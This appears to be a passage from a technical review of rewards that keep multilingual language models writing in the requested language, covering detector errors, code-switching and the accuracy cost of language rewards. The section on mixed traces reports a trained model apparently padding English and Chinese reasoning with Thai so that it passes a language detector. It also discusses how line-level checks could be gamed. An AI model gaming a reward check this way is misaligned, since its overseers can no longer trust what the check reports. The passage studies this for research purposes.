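Suppose a correct translation has a quality score of −4 and the reward has a gate at −25. If the detector recognizes correct output 70% of the time, the translation earns on average

$$0.7\times(-4)+0.3\times(-25)=-10.3$$

which is 6.3 points less than it deserves. That is a large loss on a scale where good and mediocre translations may differ by only a point or two.

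If the false alarms are random, the gate still favors the requested language, because correct translations average −10.3, far better than the −25 for wrong-language output. The main problem is noise. Among eight correct translations of a sentence, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94%, and a single −25 makes the differences between the other translations negligible by comparison, just as a real wrong-language output would.

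False alarms that depend on wording are worse. A clumsier translation with a quality score of −6 might avoid names and loanwords, so that the detector identifies its language correctly 95% of the time. It would earn −6.95 on average, compared with −10.3 for the better translation. Training would then teach the model to write text whose language the detector easily identifies, even at the expense of quality.

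Misses matter too. Let *p* be the chance that the detector accepts output in the requested language and *m* the chance that it accepts output in another one. If both outputs have the same quality score *q*, the requested language leads by

$$(p-m)(q+25)$$

With a perfect detector and a score of −4, a Bosnian answer leads a Croatian one by 21 points when the request is for Bosnian. In the parliamentary debates, GlotLID labeled 43.8% of the Bosnian sentences as Bosnian, but it also gave that label to 26% of the Croatian and Serbian sentences. Those rates would cut the lead to about 3.7 points, so the Croatian answer could receive the higher reward if its quality score were high enough.

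The languages most at risk are probably those with low recognition rates, such as Bosnian, Serbian in Latin script and many African languages with little text online. The effect on training is inferred from recognition rates measured on human writing, and a model's output may be easier or harder to label.

*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) shows that false alarms can vary sharply by language in a different kind of checker, a program that checks mathematics answers by exact match. For Qwen3-8B, the program rejected 64.2% of correct answers in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had angle brackets around the number, as in <18>. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rejected correct answers most often in English.

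The lesson for language detectors is to test them on the output of the model being trained, because patterns in that output can cause errors that a standard test does not reveal. False alarms do not always ruin training. In the same study, training with a rule-based reward raised true accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5%, even though the exact-match check remained strongly biased.

Developers could reduce false alarms by limiting the detector to plausible languages. A model translating from English into Somali is much more likely to slip into English than into Wolof, so a detector that chose only between Somali and English would probably have recognized most of the 11 Somali lines that GlotLID missed. For Bosnian, a developer could also accept Croatian and Serbian labels, but would then lose control over which of the three the model writes.

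Requiring two detectors to agree would make false alarms more common. Fedorova and colleagues found that this rule reduced wrong labels, which is useful when collecting training text. But GlotLID and OpenLID-v3 did not agree on the correct label for any of the Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian Twitter users, so a gate with this rule would have rejected all of those users' text.

### Why a single label misses mixed text

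Liu and colleagues added MaskLID to WALAR because GlotLID has trouble with mixed translations. This trouble comes from how GlotLID computes its label. It averages the vectors of all the words, so each language's score for a text is the average of its scores for the individual words. It then converts these averages into probabilities with an exponential function, which turns a moderate lead into near certainty.

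Take an invented Turkish sentence of ten words, three of them English. Suppose every Turkish word scores 10 for Turkish and 0 for English, and every English word the reverse. The averages are 7 for Turkish and 3 for English. If these are the only two languages, the probability of Turkish is

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7+e^3}\approx 0.98$$

The detector assigns Turkish a probability of 98%, although almost a third of the text is English. A high probability therefore means only that Turkish is the best single label, and part of the text can still be in another language.

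Checking a detector's second most likely label rarely helps when a text mixes two languages. Ojo and colleagues found that GlotLID's top two labels were both right for 11.9% of Basque–Spanish texts, 6.3% of English–German texts and none of the Chinese–English texts.

MaskLID hides the words of a sentence's main language and labels what is left. This finds more mixed-language text than the detector does alone, but still misses most of it. In Kargaran and colleagues' tests, GlotLID identified both languages in 9 of 440 Basque–Spanish sentences without MaskLID and in 43 with it. The count rose from 5 to 29 of 253 Hindi–English sentences, and from 0 to 22 of 712 Nepali–English sentences.

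The weak point is choosing which words to hide, because this step relies on scores for single words. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* reports that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole FLORES sentences but only 0.31 for single words. GlotLID also labeled the English phrase "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. The researchers trained a new detector, LiteLID, on single words as well as sentences. Its average for single words was higher, at 0.50, and the result for sentences barely changed.

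Poor word scores also cause false alarms. In the same study, GlotLID alone gave 98% of single-language sentences exactly the right label. Adding MaskLID, with a minimum length of 20 for the remaining text, lowered this to 83%. LiteLID with MaskLID reached 99%.

In WALAR, such a false alarm lowers the reward less than failing the language check does. The translation usually still passes that check, and wrongly removing two words from a perfect ten-word translation of a ten-word source lowers the reward by only 2.2 points.

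### How mixed traces passed a whole-response check

Long reasoning traces give a model more room to mix languages. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this when they reproduced M-Thinker, Zhang and colleagues' training method. M-Thinker's gate uses langdetect to check the whole trace and the whole answer separately.

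In the published example, the model answers a Thai question about the probability that a fraction has a finite decimal expansion. The trace switches between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a line, with a few Korean words. It is very hard to read, but the final answer, 202, is correct. But langdetect returned Thai as the only language, with a probability above 0.9999, so the response would pass the gate.

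Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the combination of this check with M-Thinker's other reward, in which a judge model compares the trace with an English one. They argue that the model reasons in English and Chinese to score well with the judge and adds enough Thai to pass the detector. A second model, trained with a whole-response language bonus but no judge, did not show the problem to the same extent. This supports their explanation, although the two models' rewards also differ in other ways.

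The team then used MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in several languages, to measure how many answers were both correct and consistently in the requested language. They labeled the language of each line and varied the share of lines that had to be in the requested language.

| Training method | At least 80% of lines | At least 95% of lines | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker, reproduced | 38.2 | 22.9 | 40% |
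| Whole-response bonus | 31.6 | 27.2 | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues' line-based method | 37.9 | 34.3 | 9% |

The reproduced M-Thinker scored highest of the three methods at the looser setting but lowest at the stricter one, so many of its correct answers must have had between 80% and 95% of their lines in the requested language. The third method has an advantage in this test because its training reward used the same measure. The whole-response bonus had no such advantage, so its smaller drop is the fairer comparison with M-Thinker.

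Zhang and colleagues trained distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues instead started from Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used different training data. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, average language consistency on MMATH in the five training languages rose from 6.0% to 99.5% for the smaller model and from 8.3% to 99.4% for the larger one. For Thai, the final figures were 99.9% and 99.5%.

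Those results came from the same langdetect rule as the reward, so they cannot rule out mixed text that the rule misses. *AdaMame* (2026) used another detector, Lingua, to count traces containing more than one language in models built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base. Two M-Thinker models had the highest rates in the comparison, more than twice the 33.2% overall rate of AdaMame's own model. The base model's rate was 56.7%. This suggests that mixing was common in M-Thinker models other than Wang and colleagues' reproduction. However, a single foreign word is enough for a trace to be counted, so a high rate does not mean that most traces were as hard to read as the Thai example.

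### Checking the response, the line or the word

A check on smaller pieces of text can catch mixing that a whole-response check overlooks. Wang and colleagues first remove mathematical expressions and then label each line with langdetect. Their score is

$$\text{line consistency}=\frac{\text{lines in the requested language}}{\text{lines in any language}}$$

Line consistency excludes lines that contain only mathematics. If a trace has 20 lines, of which 12 are Thai, 4 are English and 4 are pure formulas, its line consistency is 12/16, or 75%. A whole-response check might label the same trace Thai.

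A model could cheat this measure by putting its English reasoning into one long line. The team checked their own model for this and found that its longest lines were longer than those of the other models in most languages. But langdetect placed at least 96.7% of them in the requested language, and a prompted judge, DeepSeek-V3, found mixed language in only 0.7% to 1.6%. The judge's result is more useful because langdetect can miss heavy mixing, as the Thai example shows. A model might also exploit the formula by writing fewer words and more equations, which would leave only a few lines to check, but the team did not test this.

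Mixing within a line requires a check on words. *AdaMame* combines the share of lines that pass a language check, *L*, with the share of words that pass, *W*:

$$\frac{2LW}{L+W}$$

If every line passes but only 60% of the words do, the score is 0.75. The paper reports that a trace can score a perfect 1.0 on a check of its main language and still mix languages substantially. The combined score penalizes this mixing.

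| Unit | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | An answer mostly in the wrong language | Overlooks a large minority of foreign words |
| Line | English steps in a Thai trace | Overlooks mixing within a line; short lines are hard to label |
| Word | Single foreign words | Mislabels many words, including names and loanwords |

False alarms are more likely on smaller units because the detector has less text to classify. GlotLID's average of 0.31 for single words makes a strict word-level gate a bad idea, since almost every long answer would contain a word that the detector mislabels. A graded score tolerates such errors better. For languages with different scripts, such as Thai and English, a developer could also count the characters from each script, which requires no trained detector. This would not work for Spanish and Portuguese, which share a script.

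The right unit of text for the language check also depends on the task. A translated sentence is often a single line, so checking line by line adds nothing to checking the whole output, while a reasoning trace may have hundreds of lines.

### When mixed language is correct

People who speak several languages often mix them, especially in text messages and on social media. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this natural code-switching, which is intentional and meaningful, from a model's unrequested change of language. A detector cannot make that distinction because it has no information about what the user wanted.

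A strict check is wrong for some requests. A user who mixes Hindi and English may want a reply in the same style. A French speaker learning German needs German examples with French explanations, and a programmer who asks a question in Korean still needs code with English keywords. Even an answer in one language may need a foreign name, a quotation or a technical term with no common translation.

Developers may also want mixed reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Son and colleagues (2025) that keeps a model's reasoning in English but preserves important terms in the user's language. A gate that requires either language alone could penalize this intended mixture.

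A small tolerance allows for names and stray words. In their main results, Wang and colleagues count an answer as consistent if at least 90% of its lines are in the requested language. But no fixed percentage suits both a formal translation and a chat in two languages. For the chat, the developer would have to give the reward a list of acceptable languages for each prompt and leave code and quotations out of the check.

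## What rewarding the requested language costs in reasoning accuracy

Reasoning models can drift into another language even when the reward contains no QE score. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one also ignores language, so it pushes the model toward whichever language it reasons in best. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a Ukrainian question. Six traces are in Ukrainian, and three of those reach the right answer. The other two are in English, and both are right. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.77 and each incorrect one −1.29, so the English traces average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26. In general, the difference between the two averages is

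$$\frac{a_e-a_t}{\sigma}$$

where *a*_e and *a*_t are the shares of correct answers in English and in the requested language, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The push toward English disappears if the model is equally accurate in both languages. A language term in the reward can cancel the push, but it also closes off the model's easiest route to a correct answer.

### Cross-lingual Collapse

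Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, call this drift Cross-lingual Collapse. They used GRPO to train three small models on GPT-4o translations of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The reward depended only on the answer. To measure language, they removed formulas from each trace and counted the words written in the script of the requested language. This method needs no trained detector, but it cannot distinguish Ukrainian from Russian because they share a script.

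Each cell below gives the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of words in the requested language after training.

| Language | OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3, 0.3% | +7.4, 94.1% | +1.3, 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4, 2.3% | +6.6, 96.4% | +7.5, 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9, 14.3% | +14.5, 82.4% | +3.5, 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2, 1.4% | +16.3, 84.1% | +31.7, 8.3% |
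| Ukrainian | +37.8, 0.3% | +17.1, 0.3% | +4.9, 99.3% |

OLMo2, which learned mostly from English text, switched to English in all five languages. Llama and Qwen each drifted from the requested language in one of the five. Park and colleagues link the drift to how much text exists in a language, but the table only partly supports this, because Llama continued to use Thai and Qwen continued to use Ukrainian.

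Qwen's results give a rough idea of how much switching to English helps accuracy. Before training, Qwen solved 36.6% of the Thai problems and 34.8% of the Ukrainian ones. Training raised its accuracy by 31.7 points in Thai, where it switched to English, and by 4.9 points in Ukrainian, where it did not. Llama is an exception, since it gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai.

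Larger models differed in the same way. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model gained 33.6 points on Chinese problems, but only 0.3% of the words in its output were Chinese by the end of training. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.3 points, and 90.8% of its words were still Chinese.

Park and colleagues argue that the collapsed models improved by applying their existing English reasoning to questions in other languages. They note that after training, the larger OLMo2 model also solved in English 95.7% of the problems it solved in Chinese. This is weak support, because the share was already about 94% before training, by their figures. Stronger evidence is that the traces contained almost no Chinese and that the share of problems the model could solve only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%.

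Training on harder problems can make a model's reasoning collapse from the requested language into English. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen's traces were still 94.0% Korean. Adding harder problems to the training data cut that share to 14.5%. On MATH500, a more difficult test, it fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Supervised training on Korean solutions to the same mix of problems kept the traces in Korean, but accuracy reached only 30.9%. The difference of almost 16 points can't be attributed to English alone, because the training methods also differ.

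### What it cost to keep Ukrainian

The team then tried to prevent Llama's collapse in Ukrainian. One reward added half the share of Ukrainian words, *W*, to the score for a correct answer:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+0.5\,W$$

Another added a fixed 0.5 if at least half the words were Ukrainian and the answer was longer than ten words or symbols. Both bonuses also apply to incorrect answers. A fully Ukrainian trace therefore gets a higher reward on average than an English one unless English is at least 50 percentage points more accurate. This makes these bonuses far stronger than the 0.1 bonus that failed in Zhang and colleagues' smaller model.

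| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Bonus for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Fixed bonus | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Mostly English answers discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Less random sampling, no language term | 65.6% | 81.2% |

Every method kept the traces mostly Ukrainian, with accuracy 5 to 9 points lower than under correctness-only training. The model still improved, but by roughly half to two-thirds as much.

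The loss in accuracy was greater on harder problems. Correctness-only training raised MATH500 accuracy from 35.6% to 47.6%. When sampling was less random, which kept the traces in Ukrainian, accuracy reached only 37.4%. Park and colleagues do not give MATH500 results for the two bonuses.

The Qwen model that had collapsed into English scored 33.4% on general-knowledge questions in Korean, compared with 31.5% after ordinary GSM8K training and 31.0% with a language bonus. These differences are too small to show much about whether rewarding the requested language reduces accuracy outside mathematics.

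### M-Thinker: learning from the model's own English traces

Zhang and colleagues designed M-Thinker both to force the model to use the requested language and to make it reason better in that language. To improve the reasoning, they added a reward for matching the model's own English traces, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

Training has two rounds, each with newly selected problems. The table shows averages over the five training languages on MMATH.

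| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B in requested language | 7B accuracy | 7B in requested language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 6.0% | 58.6% | 8.3% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 language bonus | 46.8% | 0% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 42.7% | 99.5% | 61.8% | 99.4% |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, based on their second-round models beating the untrained ones. Correctness-only training still gives much higher accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the first-round models, since the correctness-only models used the same training data and had no second round. The first-round models score 14 points lower at the smaller size and about 9 points lower at the larger size. Some of M-Thinker's accuracy may also come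 from mixed-language traces that its detector missed.

The comparison with English traces helped. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy after one round was about 4 points lower, at 31.7%. The judge's quality mattered too, since replacing DeepSeek-V3 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B removed the benefit in the training languages.

### A threshold that rises during training

Wang and colleagues tested whether a slower change of language would reduce accuracy less. They compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same translated mathematics problems. Their main reinforcement learning runs used 600 GRPO updates. The languages were French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The fourth column counts correct answers with at least 90% of their lines in the requested language.

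| Training | Accuracy, five languages | Line consistency | Correct and consistent | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 46.1% |
| 0.1 language bonus | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| M-Thinker, reproduced | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% | 45.4% |
| Rising threshold | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% | 45.0% |

The language bonus lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in the cleanest comparison in the table, where both models started from the same supervised training and differed only in the bonus. With the rising threshold, the gap to correctness-only training was 1.7 points. For the 4-billion-parameter version, average accuracy was 32.9% with correctness only, 26.8% with the bonus and 33.0% with the rising threshold, which eliminated the loss.

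The rising-threshold method begins with mixed traces. The team took English solutions, translated 30% of the lines into the requested language, and trained the model on the result. Reinforcement learning then used this reward, where *S* is line consistency and τ is the threshold:

$$R=\begin{cases}1.1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } S\ge\tau\\ 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } S<\tau\\ 0.1 & \text{if the answer is incorrect}\\ 0 & \text{if the format is wrong or the text is repetitive}\end{cases}$$

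The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 updates, the software checks what share of the correct, well-formatted answers meet it. If at least 90% do, the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Going from 10% to 95% takes nine increases, or at least 360 updates.

Wang and colleagues also tried a graded bonus without a threshold, in which a correct answer earned 1 + 0.1*S*. The model changed language quickly, but throughout training it was less accurate than with the rising threshold, and it was only slightly more accurate than with the ordinary bonus. They suggest that it switched before it had learned to reason well in mixed traces.

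The way GRPO scales rewards may have contributed. In a hypothetical group of eight correct answers, four traces are 30% Thai and four are 60% Thai, so the graded rewards are 1.03 and 1.06. After GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as when half the answers in a group are wrong. With a threshold of 30%, all eight answers earn 1.1, so the group does not push the model toward more Thai. Unlike the graded bonus, which always favors the trace with the most Thai, the threshold gives the model time to practice at each level.

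Differences in starting data complicate the comparison between the rising-threshold model and the others. All the models first learned from 500,000 English examples. The correctness-only, bonus and M-Thinker models also learned from 50,000 solutions that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had written in the five languages. The rising-threshold model learned from mixed-language traces instead. This difference could explain part of its lead over the bonus model, although the weaker result of the graded bonus suggests that the threshold itself mattered.

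The losses followed a similar pattern in both studies. The table shows how many points of MMATH accuracy each method lost compared with correctness-only training. M-Thinker's figures come from Zhang and colleagues' own experiment and are for the 7B model after one round of training.

| Language | M-Thinker | 0.1 bonus, Wang and colleagues | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5.2 | 6.6 | −1.0 (a gain) |
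| Portuguese | 2.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 12.2 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Korean | 12.9 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

French and Portuguese lost the least accuracy, and Korean lost the most with all three methods. French and Portuguese share a script and much vocabulary with English, which may help a model transfer its English reasoning to them.

### LANG: hints that fade away

A strict language reward is hard to earn if a model rarely solves a problem in the requested language. *LANG* addresses this by adding part of a correct solution to the prompt during training. The solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o-mini translated them into the training languages. At training step *t*, the prompt contains this share of the solution:

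$$p_t=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The model receives the whole solution as a hint at the start, half of it halfway to step *T*, and none after step *T*. The training languages form three groups according to how much text is available. Hints end for a group once enough of its questions produce at least one answer with a positive advantage, so the model gets hints for longer in languages where it struggles.

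The hints have to be gradually reduced during training because a model can come to depend on them. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 10.1% of MMATH problems correctly and in the requested language when it was trained with full hints throughout, compared with 28.6% when the hints were gradually reduced.

The next table gives average accuracy over the ten MMATH languages, followed by the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language.

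| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7%, 5.6% | 23.8%, 6.0% |
| Correctness only | 19.0%, 7.3% | 28.9%, 3.3% |
| Correctness and language | 17.8%, 16.8% | 26.7%, 26.3% |
| *LANG* | 18.5%, 17.7% | 29.4%, 28.6% |

The ordinary language reward lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 2.2 points, less than in the other studies. *LANG* came within half a point of correctness-only training for the smaller model and passed it by half a point for the larger one. However, the correctness-only models had no hints. Hints might have raised their accuracy too, so this result does not prove that the language requirement no longer lowered accuracy.

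The paper reports that *LANG* raised the rate of correct answers in the requested language by a relative average of 24.1% across four models, compared with GRPO with a language reward. Most of that gain comes from Llama3.1-8B. Its rate fell from 10.5% to 6.5% with the ordinary language reward and reached 11.5% with *LANG*, which is 77% higher than 6.5%. The three Qwen models gained 5% to 9%, or about 1 to 2 percentage points.

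### A Greek model that stayed in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found little sign of a trade-off between reasoning in Greek and accuracy. They worked with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that use 3.6 to 4.0 billion parameters per token. Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek, even when the question was.

The team then trained the models on about 118,000 examples, mostly in Greek, half of which included a reasoning trace. For most of these traces, a commercial model solved the problem from scratch in Greek, and the team kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. After this supervised training, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5% on a Greek test of mathematics, logic and common sense, compared with 77.2% for the original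 model reasoning in English. Picking the best of 15 somewhat overstates the result, but training on Greek traces clearly did not cause a large drop in accuracy.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not language then left 98.2% of the traces in Greek. Under the formula at the start of this section, neither language gets a systematic advantage if Greek and English traces are about equally accurate, which may explain the result. English traces would also be rare, so fewer than 14% of groups of eight would contain even one trace outside Greek. A longer run or harder problems could still reveal an advantage for English.

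The study also measured how much scores vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. To detect a difference of Δ points reliably, they calculate that each method needs about this many runs:

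$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. If Wang and colleagues' models varied as much, it would take about six runs of each method to confirm the 8.2-point drop in accuracy from the language bonus, and about 140 to confirm the 1.7-point gap for the rising threshold. The comparison is only rough, because the Greek figure comes from supervised training and much of the low score came from logic questions, which MMATH does not include.

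It is still credible that a simple language reward generally lowers accuracy, because the drop recurs in separate experiments. Correctness-only training had higher accuracy for all seven models in which a language reward or gate kept the traces in the requested language: Llama-3.2-3B, both sizes of M-Thinker, both Qwen3 models and the two smaller Qwen2.5 models. If language rewards had no effect on accuracy, the probability of all seven results favoring correctness-only training would be 1 in 128. But the half-point differences between *LANG* and correctness-only training, and between M-Thinker and the rising threshold, could easily be due to chance.

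### Weaker languages or hasty training

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that a model reasons less well in languages it has seen less often. It may make more mistakes when reading or writing them, and those mistakes are more likely to spoil the answer in a long trace. The larger losses in Korean, Japanese and Thai fit this explanation, as does the larger loss on harder problems. M-Thinker's smaller model fits too, because it did about as well at mathematics in English but worse in the five training languages. After one round, its English accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 55.4% from correctness-only training, while its accuracy in the training languages was 14 points lower.

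The other explanation is that training forces the switch to the requested language too quickly and gives the model too little practice afterward. M-Thinker's second round of training raised accuracy by 7 points in the smaller model and 5 in the larger one, with no loss of language control. The rising threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost with the simple bonus, and the Greek models had tens of thousands of Greek traces to learn from.

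The English scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison support the same conclusion. The language bonus lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in the five languages and by 6.3 points in English, where the model did not have to change language, so poor Korean or Thai cannot explain the English loss. The model trained with the bonus probably got less useful practice in solving problems, because it spent its training learning to write in five languages while the correctness-only model reasoned mostly in English.

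Limits on answer length could reduce accuracy further. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a fixed token limit allows a much shorter Greek trace. Wang and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per answer in training. This was tight even for English, since the released Qwen3-8B, which writes long traces, solved only 24.2% of the English problems under that limit. The model would have had less room to reason in any of the five languages that needs more tokens than English.

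These explanations can all be true at once, and how much each contributes can vary by model. For an 8-billion-parameter model and widely used languages, most of the measured accuracy loss appears to come from the training method. For very small models, or languages with little text, there is less reason to expect a gentler schedule to remove the loss. A decisive test would train all methods from the same starting model with several seeds and set the length limit in words.

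### What readers gain from a trace they can follow

Accuracy alone understates the value of reasoning in the requested language. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the model rewarded only for correctness is slightly more accurate than the one trained with the rising threshold, at 40.0% against 38.3%. But for users who also need to read the working, it produces a correct, readable solution only 0.1% of the time, compared with 37.1% for the other model.

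One example in *LANG* is a question in Korean about how many positive divisors 196 has. One reasoning trace, in Korean, breaks the number into prime factors and then multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6. The right calculation is 3 times 3, because 196 is 2² × 7², and a Korean student or teacher could find the mistake in that line. Another trace reaches the correct answer, 9, but in English, so a reader who knows no English can't check the reasoning.

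Park and colleagues list interpretability, auditing, education and adaptation to local users among the things at stake. As a compromise, they suggest letting the model reason internally in whatever way works best and then write a short plan or explanation in the user's language. This might preserve accuracy, but the reader could not check the explanation against the reasoning that produced the answer.

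Even a full trace in the right language may not show how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of text in English and other languages. In the middle layers, the rising-threshold model's representations were about as close to English as those of the correctness-only model, and they diverged mainly in the upper layers, where the model prepares its output. *LANG* instead converted the contents of each layer into words and found the requested language throughout the network. Neither test establishes whether the written steps caused the answer. A readable trace helps people check the mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about what happened inside the model.

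## Effects on languages and tasks left out of training

Developers rarely have training data for every language their users speak, so the effect of a language term in the reward on languages left out of training matters. The term could teach a model to write in whichever language the user requests, or only to write more in the languages it was trained on. Training can also weaken skills that the reward doesn't measure, such as solving harder problems.

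### Translation into new target languages

Liu and colleagues tested whether WALAR also improved translation into languages absent from its training. They evaluated LLaMAX before and after WALAR training, using 303 translation directions from English, Arabic and Chinese into the FLORES-101 languages. They report consistent gains for the target languages in the training data and strong transfer to those left out. The averages below combine both groups, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the second group.

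| Source language | spBLEU before and after | xCOMET* before and after | Language consistency before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.34, 23.68 | 68.66, 76.42 | 90.3%, 92.7% |
| Arabic | 14.14, 17.14 | 61.38, 68.48 | 90.2%, 92.8% |
| Chinese | 12.99, 15.23 | 64.80, 72.80 | 89.7%, 92.6% |

These "unseen" languages were not new to LLaMAX, which already supported more than 100 languages before WALAR. The gains transferred from some supported languages to others. A language absent from all its training would be a much harder test.

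The unseen group is also mixed. The filters described earlier removed most targets written without spaces and the directions that were too hard or too easy for LLaMAX. The team also left out targets that MetricX does not support. Some unseen targets may therefore be languages LLaMAX could barely write, and others may be ones it already translated well.

Leaving directions out seems to have done little harm to translation quality. LLaMAX trained without the spBLEU filter scored 17.75 spBLEU for translation out of the seven test languages, compared with 18.11 with the filter. For translation into them, it scored 20.73 without the filter and 20.87 with it. The extra directions did not raise the average, although they might have helped the languages they covered.

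The evidence on language control is weaker. After training, about 7% of the outputs from all three source languages still failed GlotLID's check, even though translations into Swahili almost always passed. The failures may be concentrated in a few target languages, since the average would be the same if seven of 100 failed completely. Those could be languages left out of training or languages that GlotLID labels poorly. The 303-direction test covers only the full WALAR reward, so it can't show whether the gains on new targets came from the quality score, the word alignment or the gate.

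### Learning a language or learning to follow the request

WALAR's training data should encourage a model to learn a general rule, which is to write in the language the prompt names. Each prompt names its target language, and the targets vary, so the model can avoid the gate's minimum reward only by using that name.

Training on one language removes the pressure to match the language of the prompt. Suppose every prompt is in French and the reward includes a bonus for reasoning in French. A model that always writes French earns the same reward as one that matches the prompt's language, because both write French on every training example. They differ only on prompts in other languages, such as Italian. If the training data instead contained 11 languages in equal shares, the model that always writes French would earn the bonus on only 9% of prompts, and training would favor matching the prompt's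 language.

Dobler and colleagues tested both kinds of training in August 2026. They used nine models with up to 8 billion parameters:

- three Qwen3 base models, straight from pretraining
- three Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already trained further to follow instructions and reason
- two Gemma 3 models and SmolLM3-3B, also trained beyond pretraining

The training languages were English, Chinese, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Thai, Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Most runs used prompts in one of them, and others mixed all 11.

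The training problems came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and games. The team trained on 62 types of puzzle and kept 30 for testing. Puzzles of a given type became harder once the model succeeded in more than 70% of its last 32 attempts at that type, and could become easier if it succeeded in fewer than 10%. This adjustment matters because a puzzle that suits the model in English may be too hard for it in Telugu.

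Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. A correct answer earned an extra half point if its trace was in the rewarded language, which was English in some runs (the English bonus) and the language of the prompt in others (the prompt-language bonus).

The team used the prompt-language bonus only where at least 2.5% of the starting model's traces were in the prompt's language. The Qwen3 base models met this condition consistently. SmolLM3 and most of the further-trained Qwen3 models met it only for Chinese, while Qwen3-8B also met it for German and Russian. The evidence on this bonus therefore comes mainly from the Qwen3 base models and Gemma.

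Both bonuses worked well on the languages used in training. Among models trained on one language, those with the English bonus wrote 90.7% of their traces in English, and those with the prompt-language bonus wrote 94.9% in the training language.

When prompted in languages left out of training, models trained with the English bonus still reasoned in English 89.7% of the time. Models trained with the prompt-language bonus reasoned in the language of the prompt in only 35.0% of traces, in their training language in 51.0%, and in English in 9.0%. On these averages, a model trained only on Thai would reason in Thai about half the time when given a Korean question. A bonus for one language can teach a model to use that language even when the user writes in another.

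Some of the 35.0% may reflect what the models already did before training, when Qwen3-4B-Base reasoned in Chinese for 51.1% of Chinese prompts and in Japanese for 49.5% of Japanese ones. For the smaller Gemma model, the shares before training ranged from 5.8% for Chinese to 26.1% for French among the six languages with published figures. Without the starting rate for the same mix of models and languages, we can't tell from the 35.0% whether one-language training made models better or worse at matching the language of a new prompt.

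Training on all 11 languages solved most of the problem. With the prompt-language bonus, these models consistently used the prompt's language, whether or not they had been trained on it. With the English bonus, they used English in 99.1% of traces on untrained languages.

This was a fairly easy test of new languages. The puzzles came in only three languages outside training (Italian, Korean and Portuguese), and one mathematics test added Arabic, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. Italian and Portuguese are close relatives of French and Spanish, and none of the seven has as little text available as Telugu or Swahili. The experiment compared training on one language with training on 11 and tested no number in between, so it does not show how many languages a developer needs.

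The prompt-language bonus always rewarded answering in the language of the question, so a model could earn it by copying that language, without following any instruction about which language to use. A user who writes in English but asks for an explanation in Korean needs the model to answer in Korean.

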